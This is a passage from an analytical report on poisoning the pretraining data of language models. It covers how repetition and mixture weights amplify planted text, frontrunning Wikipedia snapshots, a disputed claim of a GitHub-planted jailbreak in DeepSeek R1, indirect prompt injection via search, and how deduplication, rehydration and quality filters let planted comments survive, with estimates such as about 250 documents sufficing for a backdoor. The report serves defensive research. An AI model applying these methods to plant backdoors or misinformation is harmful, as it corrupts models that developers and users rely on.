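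When reputable sites withdraw from a corpus, a hostile publisher's share of it can grow even if that publisher adds no pages. Suppose a corpus has 900 pages from reputable sources on some subject and 100 from hostile ones. If 28% of the reputable pages disappear, 648 remain, and the hostile share rises from 10% to 13.4%. The real effect depends on which sites leave and how many pages each one had.

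Older crawls still contain many pages collected before site owners restricted crawling. These pages are useful for topics like history or gardening, but not for recent news. Developers can also pay publishers for access, or ignore robots.txt and crawl the sites themselves. Those who rely on Common Crawl have fewer options because its crawler follows robots.txt.

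## Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv as sources that models read more than once

Many publishers now restrict crawlers, but Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv still let people copy their public contents in bulk. Wikipedia is an encyclopedia that almost anyone can edit, GitHub hosts code, and arXiv hosts research papers, often before peer review. Developers usually add each to a corpus as a separate source and decide how much the model trains on it. All three are small compared with the web, but developers can upsample them, which also repeats anything planted in them.

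### Mixture weights and repeated passes

A mixture weight is the share of training tokens that comes from one source. The average number of passes over a source is its mixture weight times the total number of training tokens, divided by the number of tokens in the source. GitHub code makes up 6.89% of Olmo 3's main mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, or 409 billion tokens. The code collection has only 137 billion tokens, so the model trains on each file about three times on average.

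Early models relied on Wikipedia far more than current ones do. Carlini and colleagues note that it supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, Google's 2018 model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, an open corpus released about two years later. GPT-3 made about 3.4 passes over Wikipedia during training and less than half a pass over the filtered Common Crawl text, according to OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model.

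In Olmo 3, Wikipedia gets less than one pass. The last column here comes from dividing the token counts that Ettinger and colleagues published.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the main mix | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| GitHub code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
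| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.8 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.7 |
| General web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.6 |

Ettinger and colleagues chose the weights by experiment. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured how well each predicted the correct answers to test questions, and fitted a formula to estimate the score of any other mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted score, while avoiding repeating any source more than about four to seven times. This procedure gives more weight to sources that raise test scores, regardless of who can edit them. It also shifted the code towards Python and away from Java and Markdown, so a Python file probably gets more than three passes.

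Text derived from Wikipedia enters Olmo 3 again in midtraining, a shorter phase that uses 100 billion tokens of selected material. About 3 billion of these tokens, or 3%, are synthetic questions and answers based on Wikipedia. The main mix contains less Wikipedia text than that, and it makes up only 0.04% of the mix. A false sentence in an article might therefore reach the model through a question and answer even if the main mix left the article out. Graf and colleagues found that when software rewrote planted text for training, about two-thirds of the false claims kept their meaning.

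### How much one altered page counts

Suppose somebody plants a false statement in one code file, one arXiv paper and one Wikipedia article, and a model trains on the whole Olmo 3 mix. On average, the model would read the code file about three times and the paper 2.4 times. The paper may also be among the academic PDFs, which Ettinger and colleagues appear to have deduplicated separately, and that would bring its total to about 3.2. The model would read the Wikipedia article 0.7 times on average, or have roughly a two-in-three chance of reading it once, compared with 3.4 times in GPT-3's training.

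If a model trains on each code file three times, 84 altered files would produce about 250 exposures, which can be enough to create a backdoor. This assumes that training on one document three times has the same effect as training once on each of three documents. No experiment seems to have tested that directly, although several come close.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that an attack's success depends mainly on how many poisoned samples the model trains on. When the researchers put more poisoned samples into each training step, the attack needed more of them in total to succeed. They suspect that the number of separate steps containing poison also matters. If they are right, repeating a source would help an attacker, because the copies usually end up scattered through training.

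*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) tested models that describe code in plain language. When 0.05% of the examples were poisoned, the backdoor almost never worked in two of the models during the first three passes over the data, then became much more effective. Too many passes could weaken it again, probably because the models memorised the few poisoned examples (only five in one case) without learning to recognise the trigger elsewhere. Each pass also repeated the clean examples, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of repeating the poisoned examples.

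Graf and colleagues planted 40 short passages that praised one company over a rival in otherwise ordinary data, and repeated them until they made up 0.001% of the training tokens. For the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, that works out at roughly 250 appearances of each passage. The model then preferred the promoted company in 63.7% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model, although most of the difference disappeared after further training as a chat assistant. Repetition evidently has some effect, but without a comparison model trained on 10,000 different passages with the same message, we can't tell whether variety would have had more.

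Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, in ordinary learning, the benefit of repeating a document falls rapidly once it has appeared more than a handful of times. The same may be true of planted text, but a defender would be safer counting every exposure in full.

### Snapshot timing on Wikipedia

Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents available for Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3. Graf and colleagues use this figure to argue that attacks on Wikipedia reach only a small fraction of a modern corpus. That limit matters to an attacker who wants to influence a model on many subjects, but much less to one who needs only a few hundred documents. The Wikipedia and Wikibooks collection has 6.67 million documents, so 250 documents would be about 0.004% of it.

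Open editing makes it easy to add false text to Wikipedia, but it also lets other editors remove it. Someone who buys an expired domain can control its pages for as long as they pay for it, whereas a vandal's edit to Wikipedia may last only minutes. In the edit records that Carlini and colleagues studied, about half of the reversions came within five minutes.

Training sets, however, come from snapshots. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to scrape the live site, so it publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia, twice a month for the English edition at the time of the study. Making a copy took nearly a day. Several programs each worked through a block of articles in a fixed order, at a speed that hardly changed between snapshots, and a public page showed when each snapshot had begun. Anyone who knew when the programs had reached an article last time could therefore estimate when they would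 reach it next. An edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even if an editor reverted it ten minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call timing an edit this way frontrunning.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of when a Wikipedia snapshot copies the article, and found that around 32% of reversions took longer than that. After allowing for edits made too early or too late, it calculated that 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would get into the snapshot. The researchers used only past records because they considered test edits unethical. Bans and rate limits would probably stop anyone from poisoning close to 6.5% of the encyclopedia, but an attacker interested in a few articles could keep trying. Most of the other language editions examined were more exposed, with a median of 8.2%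 and a maximum of 25.3%, mainly because smaller editions have more predictable snapshots. Multilingual corpora also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

One defence is to copy the articles in random order. An attacker who doesn't know when an article will be copied has to keep the false text in place throughout. Carlini and colleagues put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours, so if the copying were spread randomly over 24 hours, a single edit would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time (1 − 2.5/24). The protection is weaker if the attacker has many accounts and keeps restoring the text.

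Delayed inclusion is more thorough. Wikipedia could take the snapshot, hold it for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. The restriction to trusted editors matters because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. Neither defence helps much with a subtle falsehood on a page that few people watch.

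Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. A corpus builder could also apply the delay without Wikipedia's help, because the public edit history gives the time of every change. The delay helps only if the builder then uses the corrected text. Olmo 3, released in late 2025, uses Wikipedia text from March 2023 or earlier. Editors had over two years to fix errors in that text, but the only cleaning Ettinger and colleagues describe is removing markup and very short pages, so the old errors probably remain.

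### GitHub and the "Basilisk Venom" report

The owner of a GitHub repository decides what stays in it, so it has no equivalent of Wikipedia's volunteer editors. Olmo 3's code collection is filtered to keep files that look educational, but such filters can't be relied on to catch faulty code. Zhang and colleagues found that the pipelines they reproduced did not separate defective generated content from clean content of the same kind.

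The best-known claim of poisoning through GitHub concerns R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An online figure called Pliny the Liberator keeps a public repository of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) for more than 25 models. In January 2025, people found that R1 would drop its restrictions if a prompt told it to research Pliny's work and follow that example. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) describes this as real-world data poisoning and argues that R1 must have learned from the repository during training, since the prompt worked without an internet connection.

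This is possible, but the write-up doesn't establish it. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator give one prompt and do not say how often it worked. They had no access to DeepSeek's training data, and their account of how the text got into it is a general description of what an attacker could do. They also note that a participant in an online discussion in July 2024 predicted that planted text would take about six months to affect a model. R1's release fits that prediction, but so would many other releases.

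A result like this has other explanations. R1 could have learned about Pliny from news stories or social media and never trained on the repository. The prompt also made clear what kind of answer the user wanted, and a model with weak safety training might have complied with a similar request that named nobody. A useful control would be to replace Pliny's name with an invented one and compare success rates. Another test would be to check whether R1 can complete distinctive passages found only in the repository. R1's weights are public, so outsiders could run both tests offline.

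A similar case involving Alibaba's Qwen model shows how easily people can confuse training with live search. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, some observers thought Pliny had poisoned Qwen's training data. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, instead concluded that a key phrase had led Qwen's search tool to Pliny's GitHub page. This is indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in material it retrieves while answering. It doesn't explain the R1 result if R1 was offline, but the write-up includes no logs that would let a reader check.

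The claim has nonetheless spread as fact. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1", citing only the original write-up. The claim is more accurately described as an unconfirmed report.

### What arXiv moderators check

arXiv has more control over what people post than GitHub does. Its moderators check whether a submission is a scholarly work, belongs in its subject category and meets the formatting rules, and new authors may need an endorsement from an established one. They do not referee papers. A false result in a properly formatted paper can pass, because moderators generally don't rerun experiments, verify proofs or confirm that the data exist.

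arXiv's records are good by the standards of web data. Each paper has a named submitter and dated versions, and strangers can't edit it, so an attacker can't slip in a well-timed change as they could on Wikipedia. But corrections reach a corpus only if its builders collect the papers again. Olmo 3's arXiv text dates from April 2023 or earlier, so it may still include a paper that its authors withdrew in May 2023, and training makes an average of 2.4 passes over that text.

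### Medical misinformation in the Pile

Good sources in a corpus don't cancel out bad ones. The Pile includes biomedical literature from the PubMed database alongside text from the open web. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues tested whether a small amount of false medical text could still affect models trained on it. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the work, the team also showed how someone could hide fake articles in a web page's code, where a crawler might collect them but a visitor wouldn't see them.

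The researchers used AI to write 150,000 false medical articles in 24 hours. In one experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful content from 2,000 articles, which comes to about 500 tokens per article. Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal which models the team had poisoned.

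The increase is modest. The researchers put the articles directly into the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have passed a developer's filters. NYU Langone's summary also mentions GPT-4 and Llama 2 as targets, but a simulated attack on the Pile can't show that anyone has poisoned those models. Still, the benchmark result is worrying, because a developer who relied on those tests would have had no reason to inspect the data.

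Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Software picks out the medical claims in an answer and flags those that the graph doesn't support. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, report that the check caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that were correct, so the two figures imply that about one in five flags was a false alarm.

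The method works with any model and doesn't require access to the training data, but for the same reason it can't identify which documents a developer should remove. It also depends on the graph being accurate and up to date, so a true statement about a new treatment could trigger a false alarm until somebody adds the treatment to the graph.

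## FineWeb and the effect of deduplication on planted text

Developers repeat some sources on purpose, but they also remove much of the repetition they find on the web. This deduplication saves computing and usually gives a better model. As a side effect, someone who publishes the same planted page a thousand times may get only one copy into the corpus. However, some pipelines count the copies before deleting them and use the count to decide how often to repeat the remaining page.

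FineWeb is a 15-trillion-token English dataset that Hugging Face made from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) published their deduplication settings in *The FineWeb Datasets* and trained models to compare the alternatives.

### Exact copies

The simplest way to find duplicates is to hash each document's text and treat documents with the same hash as copies. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) did this for ten corpora in *What's In My Big Data?*, using MD5. About half of the documents in RedPajama, an open text corpus, had at least one exact copy, as did about half of the captions in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. In the Pile, over 60% of documents did, partly because its makers had deliberately repeated some sources.

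These percentages include the one copy in each group that a developer would keep. In LAION-2B-en, 1.25 billion captions fell into 342 million groups, so keeping one from each group would remove about 908 million, or 39% of the dataset. Many of the copies are trivial, such as the caption "Front Cover", which appeared a million times.

Exact hashing misses any copy that differs by one character. C4 had no exact duplicates, but Elazar and colleagues found clusters of pages made from a single template, such as phone-lookup pages that each listed a different number. The clusters stood out because unusually many documents had the same length.

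### How MinHash finds near-copies

MinHash estimates how similar two documents are from a short summary of each, which makes it practical to search billions of pages for near-copies.

In FineWeb's version, the software first lists every sequence of five consecutive words in a document. "Prune apple trees in late winter" contains two, "prune apple trees in late" and "apple trees in late winter". The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of distinct sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either one.

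The software then computes a signature for each document. A hash function turns every sequence into a number, and the software keeps only the smallest. It does this with 112 different hash functions, so every document gets 112 numbers, however long it is. For any one hash function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest number is s. This is because the smallest number across both documents is equally likely to come from any of their sequences, and their minimums match only if it comes from a sequence that both contain.

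Finally, the software divides the 112 numbers into 14 buckets of eight. It flags two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one bucket. The chance of agreement in a given bucket is s⁸, and the chance of no agreement in any of the 14 is (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. The chance that the software flags the pair is therefore:

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The formula gives a chance of about 92% when s is 0.8 (s⁸ ≈ 0.168) and about 5% when s is 0.5 (s⁸ ≈ 0.004).

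Using more hash functions makes the cut-off sharper. RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus, used 9,000, split into 450 buckets of 20. The last column applies the same formula to RefinedWeb's settings.

| Similarity of two documents | Chance of a match, FineWeb | Chance of a match, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | nearly 100% |

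Penedo and colleagues accepted the less precise cut-off because it needs much less computing and storage.

Scattered edits reduce s quickly, since each changed word alters up to five sequences. If a website republishes the gardener's 500-word article on apple trees with ten scattered words changed, s falls to about 0.82, and FineWeb's software would still flag the copy about 95% of the time. Inserting one new 20-word sentence lowers s only to about 0.95, which makes a match almost certain.

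### What happens to copies of a planted page

The software groups matching documents and keeps one from each group. Two documents that don't match each other still end up in the same group if both match a third. An attacker who needs about 250 documents in a corpus therefore can't rely on publishing the same page 250 times.

The share of documents that deduplication removes depends heavily on the source. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed about three-quarters of the filtered web pages as copies, but only 2.3% of the academic PDFs. *Fine PT-PT Web* (Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus built from Portugal's web archive, which revisits some news sites every day. Deduplication within each of the archive's collections removed about 80% of the documents that passed the filters.

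The number of duplicates found also depends on the deduplication method. *LSHBloom* (2024) reports that the paragraph-level method used for Dolma, an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute, found fewer than 40% of the duplicates in the paper's tests.

When copies differ slightly, which one is kept can affect what the model learns. FineWeb keeps one at random. If nine sites carry a gardener's article and a tenth carries a version with one false sentence, the software has a one-in-ten chance of keeping the false version and deleting the nine accurate ones. Like Olmo 3's developers, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) gave priority to recent copies when they built *WanJuan-CC*, an English corpus, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

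Ettinger and colleagues searched for exact copies across all their web pages at once, but they used MinHash to search for near-copies separately within each of 32 portions of the collection. If they assigned pages to the portions at random, up to 32 near-copies of one planted page could remain, one in each portion.

*DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper on the DCLM corpus, distinguishes copies of whole documents from text repeated inside otherwise unique documents. A comment pasted under thousands of different articles is the second kind. Matching whole documents won't remove it because the articles differ, and Graf and colleagues found that document-level deduplication made no difference to whether their simulated comments survived. Olmo 3's pipeline also searches for repeated passages, a step that removed 14% of the remaining text, but it looks only for passages of at least 500 bytes (roughly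 80 words), and many comments are shorter.

### Deduplicating within each crawl or across all of them

Common Crawl revisits many pages, so a developer has to decide whether to look for copies within each crawl or across all of them. Penedo and colleagues initially assumed that searching across all 96 crawls would give a better model. They started with the newest crawl and worked backwards, deleting text from each crawl if it matched something in a newer one. This removed as much as 90% of the text in the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens in total. But a model trained on a sample of this text did little better than one trained without deduplication.

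To find out why, they trained two models on text from a 2013 crawl. One used the 31 billion tokens left after deduplication. The other used the deleted text, which came to 171 billion tokens after they removed copies within it. The model trained on the deleted text did better. The text they had kept contained more adverts, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. A likely reason is that good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later crawls, so deduplication removes them from the older crawl and leaves the junk that appeared only once.

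When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each crawl separately, they were left with 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them matched one trained on RefinedWeb. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing groups of fewer than about a hundred copies can do harm. They also tried milder ways of removing copies across crawls, such as keeping one document per web address, but all of these made the models worse, so FineWeb deduplicates only within each crawl.

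Deduplicating each crawl separately gives weaker protection against planted text, because one copy of a planted page can survive from each crawl. A page could appear in FineWeb up to 96 times, but only if it stayed online for about a decade and Common Crawl fetched it in all 96 crawls. Deduplicating across all the crawls would normally leave only one copy.

Deduplication does not remove a planted page that exists only once, and it increases that page's share of the corpus by removing copies of other pages. In FineWeb's experiment, deduplication across all crawls reduced about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, so a unique page's share would have risen about ninefold. The increase may not matter much for backdoors, which seem to depend more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the corpus.

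### Reworded copies and newly generated text

MinHash compares wording, so it will usually miss a page that makes the same false claim in different words. It also finds no match when a program writes new text for every request, as some tarpits (website components that feed crawlers endless generated pages) do. How much this helps an attacker depends on whether models learn from near-copies the same way they learn from exact copies.

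Removing repeated passages reduces what a model can recite. *Merlin* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Lee and colleagues in which this cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold. However, even a few remaining copies can have an effect. *Hubble* (2025) reports that models preferred the exact wording of an inserted sentence to a paraphrase when the training data contained as few as four copies.

The experiment closest to the case of planted text used copyright traps, artificial passages that an author hides in a work to check later whether a model has trained on it. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) trained a model on books that contained such traps and tested how well its predictions distinguished these traps from unseen ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 with ten exact copies of each trap, 0.87 with ten slightly different copies, and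 0.59 with one copy. The slight differences could also let the traps escape the usual search for repeated passages.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, later measured the effect of a near-copy as a fraction of an exact copy's. A 100-token passage with a tenth of its tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model. Paraphrases by other AI models counted for only 0.13 to 0.34, and most of that seemed to come from words they still shared with the original. Deduplication would usually reduce 100 exact copies to one, but 100 paraphrases that survive it would count for about 13 to 34 exact copies if these effects simply add up.

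Many near-copies remain even in a cleaned corpus. SlimPajama is RedPajama with 49.6% of its bytes removed by document-level deduplication. Shilov and colleagues chose 100 passages that each still appeared about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, and estimated that each also had about 4,000 close variants.

Research on code also suggests that wording matters most for memorisation. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) found that the number of near-copies with similar text in Olmo 3's midtraining data strongly predicted whether the model would closely reproduce a piece of code. Counting code with a similar meaning but different text added little to the prediction in four of the five programming languages.

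But an attacker often wants a model to adopt a claim or a behaviour rather than recite a passage, and for that purpose a text's meaning may matter more than its exact wording. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared how training on a document and on its translation would change a model's weights. In weaker models, the two changes were often no more alike than those from unrelated documents, but they became more alike as models became more capable. Kazdan and colleagues also found that in an already deduplicated corpus, documents with very similar meanings became common faster than expected once the sample exceeded about ten million documents.

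If stronger models treat reworded pages more like repeats, deduplication that compares only wording may become less useful against planted claims. This is an inference, because Kazdan and colleagues did not test poisoning. Researchers have measured the effect of deduplication on benchmark scores and memorisation, and Graf and colleagues measured whether planted comments survive it. No one appears to have published an experiment that plants exact and reworded copies of a poisoned document, runs a full pipeline with and without deduplication, and compares how often the attack succeeds.

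### Rehydration and the value of being copied

*FineWeb2* describes a way to deduplicate across all crawls without the loss of quality that Penedo and colleagues found. The software records the size of each group of copies before deleting all but one. Developers can then repeat some of the remaining documents during training, a step the paper calls rehydration.

The number of times a document is repeated depends on the size of its group of duplicates, but more copies do not always mean more repeats. The developers calculate what share of documents their quality filters remove at each group size. The size with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, so the model trains on those documents ten times. Sizes with a removal rate above the overall rate get a weight of 1, and the rest get weights in between. In French, the filters removed an unusually large share of the pages with no copies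 and of those with the most copies, so group sizes in the middle get the highest weights. The developers found a similar pattern in most of the other languages they checked.

Other schemes favor copied pages more directly. Tang and colleagues proposed a rule in 2024 under which a page with two to five copies appears three times in training, and one with more than a thousand appears ten times. The FineWeb2 developers objected that the most-copied pages tend to be worse. In the Portuguese corpus, Vinagre and colleagues gave larger groups of duplicates higher weights but capped the weights for very large ones, which often consist of spam. They store the weights with the documents, so anyone training on the corpus can choose whether to use them.

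FineWeb2 tested rehydration by training models with about 1.5 billion parameters in nine languages, using 350 billion tokens for each. Rehydration generally improved benchmark scores, including in languages where deduplication alone had made little difference. The benchmarks covered skills such as reading comprehension and general knowledge, but not resistance to planted text.

Rehydration might give an attacker a reason to publish copies of a planted page. In French, a page with no copies would get a weight of 1, but one with the right number of copies could get a weight of up to 10, and 25 different pages at that maximum would produce 250 exposures. This is an inference from the rule, and no published study seems to have tested it. The pages would still have to pass the quality filters, and the attacker would have to guess the best group size in advance, because it varies between languages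 and datasets. Even at the maximum weight, a page with 1,000 copies would appear ten times, compared with 1,000 times without deduplication.

The group size also doesn't show why a page has many copies. Many people may have republished it, one person may have posted it on many sites, or Common Crawl may have collected it repeatedly over several years. Developers could count separate domains instead, but a publisher like the Pravda network, with about 150 sites, could still get a high count.

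Olmo 3's pipeline avoids this problem because it discards the record of how many copies each page had, although Ettinger and colleagues regard a high number as a weak sign of quality. It repeats pages according to their quality scores instead, so an attacker can't increase a page's weight by copying it.

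## Dolma 3 and the fate of planted comments under quality filtering

Olmo 3's developers repeat web pages according to their quality scores, and Reflection AI does the same using its own classifier. A comment shares the score of the article above it, so a comment planted under a high-scoring article can be repeated along with the article.

### Rules and classifiers

Quality filtering usually starts with rules that a program can check by counting. Penedo and colleagues chose some of FineWeb's rules by experiment. They measured more than 50 properties of a better and a worse collection of web text, picked the properties that differed most, trained models to test 16 possible cut-offs, and kept three. The filter removes a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.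 Together the rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised benchmark scores by about 1%. They catch menus, keyword lists and badly formatted pages, but a false statement in an ordinary paragraph doesn't trigger any of them.

Classifiers usually come next. DCLM and Dolma 3 both use fastText, a program that learns a set of numbers for each word or short phrase from examples of good and bad documents. It scores a new document by averaging the numbers for everything in the text and converting the result into a probability that the document belongs with the good examples. This needs so little computing that developers can run it on billions of pages. DCLM used about 400,000 examples, half of them good, and kept the top-scoring 10% of pages.

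Because the score is an average, a single false statement hardly affects it. For example, changing "late winter" to "late summer" in a 500-word article on pruning apple trees alters only one word in 500.

FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb selected for educational value. Penedo and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3 to score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, then trained a much smaller model to predict those scores. They ran the smaller model on all of FineWeb and kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. With equal amounts of training text, a model trained on the selected pages correctly answered 57% of the questions in ARC, a school science test, compared with 46% for one trained on ordinary FineWeb.

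### What the labels reward

DCLM's good examples were answers to written instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The bad examples were a random sample of web pages, many of which were presumably fine. A high score therefore means a page reads like an explanation. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes a classifier that was trained on the same kinds of examples and gave many well-written, informative pages a 0% chance of being good. It may have learned to give news articles low scores because they aren't in question-and-answer form.

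FineWeb-Edu's labeling instructions give points for relevance to school subjects and clear writing, and none for accuracy. The small classifier achieved an F1 score of 82%, but that score measures agreement with Llama 3, whose labels the test treated as correct.

Style alone can change the result of quality filtering. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) used a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, aiming to keep the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages went from a failing score to a passing one. These figures are approximate because the model may have added or dropped some information. Human raters scored 100 of the documents an average of 0.77 points lower than the language model did. The gap may be smaller on typical pages because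 the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) reports the most direct test of whether quality filters favour accurate text. It used a replica of an older filter, GPT-3's, which favoured text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. The researchers scored 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no significant difference. The accuracy ratings applied to outlets, and an unreliable outlet also publishes true stories, which would narrow any gap. But a filter that favoured accurate text should still have scored the reliable outlets somewhat higher. More recently, Zhang and colleagues found that a public pipeline for filtering code passed 93.6% of samples from a service that deliberately generates faulty code, compared with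 95.0% of real code.

Developers use such filters anyway because they judge a filter by the benchmark scores of the models trained on its output. In the DCLM study, 16 AI students and professors rated about 500 pages as good or bad training material. Filters that agreed more closely with these ratings did not produce better models. Choosing training data by benchmark scores is reasonable, but it means that nobody has selected these classifiers for their ability to reject false or planted text.

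### The HalfLife estimate

In July 2026, Graf and colleagues published HalfLife, a method for estimating how likely planted text is to get from a web page into a training corpus. To apply it to reader comments, they searched 181,857 pages from 200 files in a late-2025 Common Crawl archive for comment sections. Without posting anything on live websites, they replaced real comments in the stored copies with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, then ran the copies through the tools used to build Dolma 3.

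The estimate is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given that the text passed the earlier ones. The last column applies those figures to a million crawled pages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left from a million |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment remains after text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,840 |
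| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The three filters together pass 5.5% of the pages that reach them. Multiplying the rates for all stages gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, so about 0.13% of crawled pages could carry a planted comment into the corpus. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, which doesn't match this product.

To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, the number that planted a backdoor in experiments covered later, an attacker would have to try about 187,000 random pages (250 ÷ 0.00134). Nearly 97% of those pages would have no comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300, since roughly 4% of comments on such pages survive extraction and filtering. A program could post that many comments without much difficulty if the sites accepted them.

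In what appears to be a larger sample, Graf and colleagues found that 23% of pages with comment systems (84,429 of 372,883) let people post without an account. If the same share applies to the 3.4% of pages in the main estimate, the chance of inclusion falls to about 0.03% for a program that can't register accounts, and the program would have to try more than 800,000 random pages. The smaller figure of 6,300 would still hold for an attacker who could find enough open forms.

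#### Pages matter more than comments

The quality filter passed nearly half of the pages that reached it, the highest share of the three filters. Much of the earlier loss had little to do with the comments, since a page in Portuguese, for example, fails the English filter whatever its comments say. The rule-based and language filters together passed 11.6% of pages with planted comments, while Olmo 3's developers kept 15.4% of all their web pages after similar steps. The samples differ, so I wouldn't read much into the gap.

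Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed all three filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference they don't consider significant. They also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which earlier versions had survived, but the survival rate did not improve significantly. One comment that passed claimed that gravity doesn't exist in Australia. The page's quality score was nearly 300 times the minimum for its topic, education and jobs.

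These results suggest that the surrounding page largely determines whether a comment survives. Careful wording doesn't help an attacker much, and an absurd claim doesn't necessarily hurt. An attacker who chooses good pages in the right language may do better than the 0.13% average, which doesn't account for that choice.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is larger than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents available for Dolma 3. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of documents left after processing. The 0.13% also assumes a planted comment on every page with a comment section, so it describes how much of the web is exposed to this kind of attack. A real campaign would reach only some of those pages.

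#### What the simulation leaves out

Spam filters, moderators and limits on repeated posting can stop a comment before it appears or remove it soon afterwards. These defences run on the website's servers, so a stored copy of the page shows little sign of them. Graf and colleagues confirmed that automated comments could be posted and extracted on test copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comment systems. But a test copy with default settings has no moderator and probably fewer defences than a busy site, so the true survival rate for comments from an automated campaign could be much lower than 4%.

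The estimate also starts with pages that Common Crawl has already fetched. An attacker has to post before the crawler arrives and can't be sure that it will visit a given page. But a comment that stays up for years has a new chance to be collected at every crawl.

The study covers only the Dolma 3 pipeline. FineWeb-Edu keeps less than a tenth of FineWeb's tokens, so its classifier might remove more of these pages. Commercial developers may use different crawlers and filters, and they generally don't publish enough detail for outsiders to repeat the calculation. Graf and colleagues warn that planted text could be more concentrated in languages with less text online, but they measured survival only in an English pipeline.

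### Advertisements and rewritten text

Anyone can buy advertising space on other people's websites through an automated exchange, but the HalfLife analysis found no route into the corpus for these adverts. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. About 93% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advert, because Common Crawl doesn't run the scripts that fill the slots.

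They then revisited 10,000 pages with a browser that ran the scripts. Three-quarters of the slots now led to advertising frames, but browsers isolate these frames from the rest of the page, so the adverts didn't appear in the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, none of it written by an advertiser. Most of this text was topic links that Google had generated, and the rest was stray code. The tests left out sponsored articles and adverts that site owners place themselves, which can be part of the page's ordinary text. Those usually require a deal with each publisher, so they are harder to use on a large scale.

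Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text by inserting it into pages that had passed the quality filters, then asking GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They used roughly 250 to 300 documents for each of four kinds of attack.

| Planted text | Measured result | Share preserved |
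|---|---|---|
| Claim that one company is better than another | Claim remains | 65.3% |
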